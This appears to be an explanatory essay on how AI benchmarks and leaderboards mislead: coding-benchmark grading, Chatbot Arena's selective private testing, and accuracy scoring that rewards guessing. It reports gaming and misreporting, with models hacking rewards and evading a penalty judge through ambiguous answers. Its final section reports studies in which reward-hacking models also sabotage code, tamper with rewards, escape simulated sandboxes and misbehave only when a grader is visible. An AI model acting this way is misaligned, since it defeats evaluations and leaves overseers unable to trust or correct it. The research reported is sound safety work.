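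Judging quality can fail a working answer on a point of style, much like the narrow tests in Verified. One FrontierCode task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the attempt failed because the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function in case it changed later. That is a reasonable preference, and Lu and colleagues defend the grading by arguing that a human contributor would have to infer the maintainer's wishes from the same information.

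Instead of sealing the harness to prevent lookups, Artificial Analysis lets agents use the internet on FrontierCode and has software and a model read the record of each attempt. An attempt that found the published solution gets zero. This keeps the conditions closer to real work, but the result depends on the reviewing model's judgment. For Terminal-Bench, whose tasks and solutions are public, an agent may read a library's documentation but may not fetch the answer, and a search that finds nothing isn't penalised.

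Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination, as Cursor does with CursorBench. Outsiders could audit Verified and Pro only because those tasks were public, so for FrontierCode they mostly have to rely on Cognition's own claim of 81% fewer errors than Pro. Cognition's announcement applies that figure in one place to wrong answers accepted and in another to all grading errors.

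Companies with a commercial interest in the results make most of the replacements, probably because the work is too expensive for most academic groups. FrontierCode's original tasks took at least 6,000 hours to create, at 40 hours each. The academic team behind SWE-bench has moved away from bug fixes. In its CodeClash benchmark, models pursue a goal instead of a specific task, and in ProgramBench they write whole programs from scratch.

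New tasks don't stay hard for long, either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal, reports that the strongest agents already cluster near the top of the leaderboards for benchmarks with newly written tasks.

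## A chatbot leaderboard and the choice of which version to enter

SWE-bench's answers could leak because its tasks and their fixes were public. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, has no answer key to leak because visitors write the questions and judge the answers themselves. Its leaderboard became the best-known ranking of chatbots. But the site let companies test unreleased versions of a model in private, and a company that tests many versions can publish the one that scored highest by luck or because voters liked its style.

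### How votes become scores

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site also discards votes from conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its name.

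Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that met strong opponents. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines who is likely to win:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe calculating the scores with a logistic regression, which finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The scores can be used to compare two models even if voters never saw them paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

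### Meta's two Mavericks

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public, and users soon noticed that it lacked the emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry.

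The site then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the site said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference".

The site also tested the released version, which ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. The model ranked 15th of 101 at its release on Epoch AI's capabilities index, published in *Llama 4 Maverick*, which is respectable but far from second.

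Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had published a policy that let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, get the results privately, and withdraw the models if they chose. But Meta had advertised Maverick's value for money using the score of the experimental version, which buyers couldn't get.

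The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limit the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A company may list a model up to two weeks before release if it confirms in writing that it will release the identical model, and the site removes the entry if the released model differs. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allowed a company to choose the system prompt for its public model, but the current version no longer mentions this.

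### Private tests and shared data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the Llama 4 entry was part of a wider problem. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March alone, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including the site's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are estimates because models don't always identify their makers correctly.

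Testing on the site also gives companies data, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. The site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. One model appeared in 34% of a day's battles, while another company's most frequently shown model never exceeded 3.3%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

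To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from the site. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from visitors, with GPT-4o choosing between its answers and those of a Llama model:

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
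| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Singh and colleagues conclude from the last column that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. The evidence doesn't establish this, because there is little reason to expect practice at answering chat prompts to raise a score on such an exam. A fairer test would use chat prompts from another source.

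Arena disputed much of the study in a published reply. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how the data would affect a score based on human votes. This last objection is fair, because although ArenaHard's results agree closely with the site's rankings, that agreement might not last once a company starts training for it.

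The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. The 2024 text described private tests, but the site had presumably not said explicitly that companies could test several versions, because it promised in its reply to do so.

### What luck adds to the best score

Suppose a company enters 27 versions of a model that are all equally good. Because a limited number of people vote, each measured score is the true score plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Any one score has about a 1 in 44 chance of being more than 2s above the true score, but the chance that at least one of the 27 is that high is 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores exceeds the true score by 2.00s.

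Singh and colleagues measured how large s can be by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% margin of about 21 points, and dividing that margin by 1.96 gives an s of about 11. Scores become more precise with more votes. In November 2026, a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of 10 points, or an s of about 5.

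| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | If s = 11 | If s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 | 11 |

In its reply, the site estimated about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, so the simple calculation gives roughly the right size. Singh and colleagues got much larger figures from simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The site objected that they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The objection was reasonable, because those figures would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the voting noise.

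Even a small excess can matter when scores are close together. In the standings for mid-November 2026, ten points separated tenth place from fourth.

The excess from luck also fades. If a model wins its place with a lucky score from 3,000 votes and then collects 9,000 new votes, only a quarter of the excess remains. If the site ignores the old votes, none of it remains. The site was right about this, but the company has already announced the high score by the time the score settles.

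### What luck can't explain

Luck would not have moved Maverick from second place to below models from the previous year. The experimental version differed from the released one in ways that voters could see, and new votes do not remove an advantage of that kind. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 27 versions differ from one another for three independent reasons:

| Reason for the differences | Standard deviation in rating points | Average contribution to the winner's lead |
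|---|---|---|
| Luck in the votes | 5 | 2 |
| How useful the answers are | 10 | 9 |
| Length, formatting and tone | 20 | 35 |

The combined standard deviation is √(25 + 100 + 400), or 22.9, so the winner leads the average version by about 46 points. Each reason's share of that lead is proportional to the square of its standard deviation, so style accounts for three quarters of it. More voting would remove only the two points that come from luck.

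Voters do seem to reward style. Li and colleagues, who work on the leaderboard, added style to the regression alongside the two models' scores. They included the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length, and similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The regression estimates how much each feature affects votes and attributes the rest to the models. Length had the largest effect. With these features accounted for, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

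The site later added tone and emoji to the regression. According to Arena's post on sentiment control, this lowered the ranking of models such as the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the correction. A reply that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression then counts some of its quality as style. To separate quality from style, they would need to show people the same answers at different lengths.

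The site replied to Singh and colleagues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That's true if the company wants to know which model voters prefer. But the votes record approval on first reading, the same signal that misled OpenAI in the GPT-4o update. Here too, a company could choose a more pleasing version and report it as a better one.

### Choosing against training

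Choosing among finished versions has a weaker effect than training on a reward. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions gains 2s, but a gain of 3s takes about 450 versions and a gain of 4s about 20,000. As with the medical answers picked by rubric score, choosing can only favour traits that some version already has, while RL can produce new ones.

In the training experiment, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is worth about 200 rating points against that one opponent under the Bradley–Terry formula, compared with 10 to 22 points of luck from testing 27 versions. The comparison is loose, because a model did the judging and the experiment trained on examples instead of using RL.

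Companies can both customize a model to please people and choose among versions by testing them. Meta's experimental version was customized to please people before voters saw it, and the private tests may then have helped Meta choose among such versions. If a company builds its next 27 versions around the last winner, it starts from the traits that won, and several rounds of this begin to work like slow training.

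### When reuse did little harm

Computer vision has a reassuring precedent. For years researchers compared their programs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and published the versions that scored best on the same test images. If that had fitted the programs to those images, they should have scored worse on new ones, with the largest drops among the later programs.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this with new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the programs ranked in mostly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test came with more than a point on the new one, so later programs lost less than earlier ones. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder,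 not because the old test had been reused.

The amount that luck can add to the best score helps explain this. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points. Even the best of 20,000 equally good programs would gain less than one point from luck, while the programs in the study differed by more than 20 points. On Chatbot Arena, the gain from luck in choosing the best of 27 tests can be as large as the gap between several neighbouring models.

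ImageNet also grades each answer against a fixed label. A wrong answer earns no credit for its style, so choosing by score mostly favoured programs that recognized more pictures. Reusing a test therefore probably does little harm when the test is large and its scores are hard to raise without getting better at the task. Chatbot Arena has many votes in total, but a new model has only a few thousand, and voters can like an answer for many reasons.

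### The leaderboard in 2026

The site has been called Arena since January 2026. In early July, its text ranking had 7.15 million votes on 369 models, with the top ten within about 30 points of each other, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Arena therefore has a commercial interest in keeping the companies it ranks willing to take part.

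Companies may still test several private versions, and the published rules don't require them to say how many. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Instead, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also reports the range of ranks that each score's margin of error allows.

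IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, shows why the range is needed. In the week of 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points, give or take 10, and the older Gemini 4 Argon had 1522, give or take 5. The summary treats them as tied.

Arena now measures more than approval. According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), it also checks the factual claims in answers. Since June it has ranked agents by signals from real sessions, such as whether users have to correct them, and in October it added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

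Arena also had to revise two of these signals that autumn. One originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model could score on this signal only after making an error, so careless models had more opportunities to score than careful ones. The other gave credit for recovering from failed commands but not for avoiding them. The revised versions count every turn or command. As training rewards, the old versions could have taught a model to make mistakes and then correct them.

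In July 2026 Arena also introduced AutoEvals, which, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, ranks models using reward models built from millions of visitors' preferences. Testing a version used to take at least a thousand human votes, which limited how many a company could compare. A reward model can score far more versions, but it repeats the same errors, so more scoring doesn't average them out the way more votes average out chance. If reward models have learned visitors' taste for long, well-formatted answers, a company that uses them to choose among hundreds of versions will get more of that style.

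## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Arena's voters can reward an answer for its style. Most other benchmarks avoid this by grading against an answer key or a set of tests, but they usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that guesses when it is unsure scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

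### Why a guess never loses

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, that answer earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. So guessing scores higher on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right, and it never scores lower on average.

A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365. A model that guesses on 10,000 such questions gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, yet it outscores a model that always admits ignorance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average.

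### What a wrong answer has to cost

The remedy is an old one from school exams, some of which take off points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9 points. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence:

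| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first two rules and decline under the third. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, but the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2.

A developer can get the same effect without negative scores by giving a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" t points and a wrong answer 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores higher on average than declining when p is greater than t.

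Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the scoring rule, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses 9 points. One model can then do well at every penalty level by adjusting how confident it must be before it answers. Most earlier tests with penalties kept them hidden from the model. With a hidden penalty, a model that guesses readily scores better when the penalty is low and a cautious one scores better when it is high, and developers will disagree about which penalty is right.

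### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Introducing SimpleQA* says that a model should ideally get as many right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. The grader records "not attempted" as a separate result, but developers often report only the share of right answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models. The first three rows below are its figures, and the last two apply the penalties:

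| | GPT-5 Thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with penalty 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would rank it below the other model. Neither model does well, since declining every question would score 0 under both penalties.

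Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They ran the comparison again and found a wider gap in accuracy, with GPT-5-mini at 16.0% and o4-mini at 20.6%. They then told both models that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, which showed that o4-mini, the older model, had led only because it guessed without being told to.

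### How the main benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. These include the science exam GPQA, the broad academic test Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" probably falls into the lower group, so even this scale can reward making something up. Rubrics that give credit for covering more points, like those for medical answers, create a similar incentive.

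Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This doesn't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### What the paper proves about pretraining

The paper also covers pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection is true.

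The proof turns the model into a lie detector. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then test this detector on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half random falsehoods. The theorem says that

share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2 × detector's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

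Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their true share of the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The factor of 2 comes from the mixture, in which each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The detector accepts a falsehood only if the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share.

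A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. Birthdays are a clear example, because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. For facts like these, the paper shows that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

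Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it reads text in chunks rather than letter by letter. A related model that reasons before answering spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to decline to answer. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but pretraining doesn't produce one because it would predict text very badly.

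### The argument about leaderboards

The paper also proves in a few lines that declining to answer is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, but the proof doesn't cover what developers do. The argument that leaderboards keep models hallucinating also assumes that developers follow the scores and that models could decline more often if the scores allowed it.

The *Nature* version supports it with an experiment. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined to answer. With the usual questions, which state no scoring rule, the results were:

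| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Right minus wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, yet a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for every model. When the questions stated the rule, the check improved the score of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues used a different method there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined.

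This shows that scoring by accuracy penalizes a useful technique, but not that any company has dropped one for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5 Thinking mini, which declines to answer half of the questions in SimpleQA, while nearly all the main benchmarks still graded answers only as right or wrong. Developers can therefore resist the incentive that accuracy scoring creates.

### From the score to the model

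A scoring rule influences a model in several ways. Developers compare data, architectures and training methods by their benchmark scores and keep the ones that do best. They also use scores to choose which finished version to release, much as companies chose among versions on Chatbot Arena. Both kinds of selection favor models that guess, because guessing raises their scores slightly.

The most direct route is to use the benchmark's rule as a reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that developers use both as a test and for RL. The reward is zero for any response without the right number. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at a hard problem, the model guesses six times, gets one right, and says "I don't know" twice. GRPO would give these advantages:

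| Response | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One right guess | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Five wrong guesses | −0.38 each | −0.71 each |
| Two "I don't know" | −0.38 each | +0.71 each |
| Average of the six guesses | +0.13 | −0.24 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, training scores an honest "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer and makes guessing more probable. Deducting one point for a wrong answer makes training favour the admission. This works only if the model sometimes says "I don't know", so developers may first have to teach it to do so by example.

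### Whether users want to hear it

A chatbot that declines half of its users' questions may lose them to one that always answers, even if most of the extra answers are wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, with 6 points from right answers and 56 from wrong ones. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. Most people would be better off without those answers, at least on questions this obscure.

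The right threshold still depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a company has to pick a default, and a test that states the rule doesn't measure whether the default is sensible. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It takes off 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It doesn't tell the products this rule, so it measures what customers actually get. A developer could reasonably use both kinds of test.

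### Gaming the penalty

A model can also learn to escape the penalty. *KARL* (2026), which describes an RL method for teaching models the limits of their knowledge, reports that this happened when a single model judged whether each response was right, wrong or a refusal. The trained model began to write ambiguous responses, which the judge counted as right if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't, so they were never penalized. The solution was to check first for set phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

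The threshold formula also assumes that the grader marks wrong answers as wrong. With a lenient grader, like the one in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, guessing can score more on average than the half point for "I don't know" in almost every case.

The simplest way to game a test is to decline every question. This scores 0, which can be a good score on a hard test. It also gives a hallucination rate of 0%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. In mid-2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on one benchmark, at 1%, but it is a tiny model that probably declined nearly everything it didn't know. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

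### When the confidence is wrong

A penalty for wrong answers sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model still has to know how likely it is to be right. If it is 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 9 points and lose 3 points per question on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists causes of such overconfidence that are unrelated to benchmarks, including training on human preferences, which rewards confident responses whether or not they are right.

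In the *Nature* experiment, models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar test, which it calls a "penalty-blind" study. Researchers told 11 leading models that they could lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident.

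Stating the penalty in a prompt is therefore not enough. But a score below zero shows overconfidence that accuracy hides, and training on penalized scores could reduce it because the reward depends on whether the answer was right, not on how sure the model was. Models may also have lost some calibration that training could recover. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's data on GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after RL.

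### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

The best-known new test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason for the test's design. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models are told beforehand that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

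When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting was more accurate (39% against 36%), but it answered wrongly on 81% of the questions it didn't get right.

A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has harder questions, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68%, but ranks third with 46 because it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. The winner depends on the penalty, since Fable would lead if each wrong answer deducted less than about half a point.

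Google's Gemini 4 Carbon knows somewhat more than Gemini 3 Pro, but it improved mostly by guessing far less and declining to answer instead. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it got about 40% of all questions wrong. Memorized questions don't seem to explain the improvement, because across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

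Some developers have adopted the rule for their own reports. Kalai and colleagues credit the "net score", right answers minus wrong answers, to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic used it as the main measure on three factual tests. On one of them, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33.

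Kalai and colleagues warned that one new test would achieve little against hundreds that reward guessing, and asked for changes to the main scoreboards. Artificial Analysis partly did this by adding AA-Omniscience to its overall Intelligence Index. Version 4 gave accuracy and hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each, which was too little to change the ranking of GPT-5.5, the leader by three points in 2026. The website Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, but at that weight the 50-point gap lowered GPT-5.5's index score by only about three points.

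Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its index and the hallucination rate 5%. These weights still discourage wild guesses on that benchmark. If a model gets 60% right, 10% wrong and declines the rest, one more guess raises the index on average only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being right. But a revised form of Humanity's Last Exam also counts for 10%, and there a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer.

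It is harder to establish whether companies train on such scores. *KARL* and *Honesty over Accuracy* both propose doing so, as research methods. Training with a penalty would produce a fall like Google's, from 88% to 11%, but better calibration from some other source could too, and the leaderboard figures don't show which one caused it.

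## What models learn from being graded

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model learns to guess because some guesses earn a point. A model trained on thousands of graded tasks can also learn what those tasks have in common, for example that a program checks the result at the end and the reward depends on passing that check. An eval has the same structure, so a model may carry habits from training into an eval but behave differently in work that nobody scores. The eval would then measure only how the model behaves when it is tested.

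### From cheating on coding tasks to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code, although no environment rewarded either. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute without production environments and found some of the same misconduct.

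Researchers had already seen narrow training change a model's behavior more broadly. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines. When the user in the training examples wanted the insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model learned to write it without changing in other ways. A plausible explanation is that training a model to do something also strengthens the traits of an assistant that would choose to do it, unless there is a harmless reason for doing it.

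MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same idea as a remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in those environments, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could learn this message in advance. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the misalignment. A prompt may work better because it is in the model's context when the model cheats.

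### Eighty exploitable environments

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model of the company's large Opus class on 80 real RL environments (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In each environment, either a model had hacked the reward during a real training run or reviewers had found that a model could. The researchers then put the trained model through simulations, some based on that summer's security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A second language model simulated every tool's response, so the trained model could not affect real systems.

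The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems belonging to others. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. The researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none misbehaved as much.

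Astral Codex Ten reports that the trained model did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it in a prompt that a grader would score it and by making the grader visible in its environment.

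This model would therefore have scored about the same as its predecessor on an alignment suite made only of ordinary requests. A team could detect the difference by running each alignment task twice, once as an ordinary request and once with a visible grader.

Astral Codex Ten's author finds the result very slightly reassuring because the damage seems to stay within tasks that resemble tests. The blogger Nostalgebraist saw overconfidence and clickbait phrasing, but no elaborate deception, in everyday work with models that have a record of cheating on benchmarks. Nostalgebraist has a similar theory, that reflexes such as a writing style carry over from training to ordinary use, while planned cheating does not, because the model cheats only where cheating serves its goal.

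The theory fits Qi and colleagues' results but not those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model sabotaged code without any reward for it. The theory also assumes that a model can tell ordinary work from a test. Telling them apart is harder in programming, where a user's project often has a test suite and the user asks the agent to make the tests pass.

The experiment also doesn't show how many bad environments it takes to produce this behaviour. Qi and colleagues chose the worst ones they could find, and normal training contains far fewer like these. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026, its staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after a fix. Anthropic thinks this work is a major reason its public models behave better, but suspects the faults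 it missed contributed to the summer's incidents.

### Whose preferences the model follows

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or its user, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs change the model's behaviour.

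When a prompt states the grader's preference, capable models often recognise the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and for that reason wrote code in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore trained the models to hold beliefs about the grader's preference, using thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.

In one pair of experiments, the documents concerned quotation marks in the programming language Python, where single and double marks mean the same thing. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double marks, and that OpenAI's leadership wants single marks. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

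grader gap = rate of double marks when the grader prefers them − rate of double marks when the leadership prefers them

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both preferences, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the leadership. The documents give the leadership the opposite preference because a model that read only about the grader's preference might infer that everyone shares it. The second copy is needed because a model may use double marks most of the time regardless of anyone's preference, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels out that tendency.

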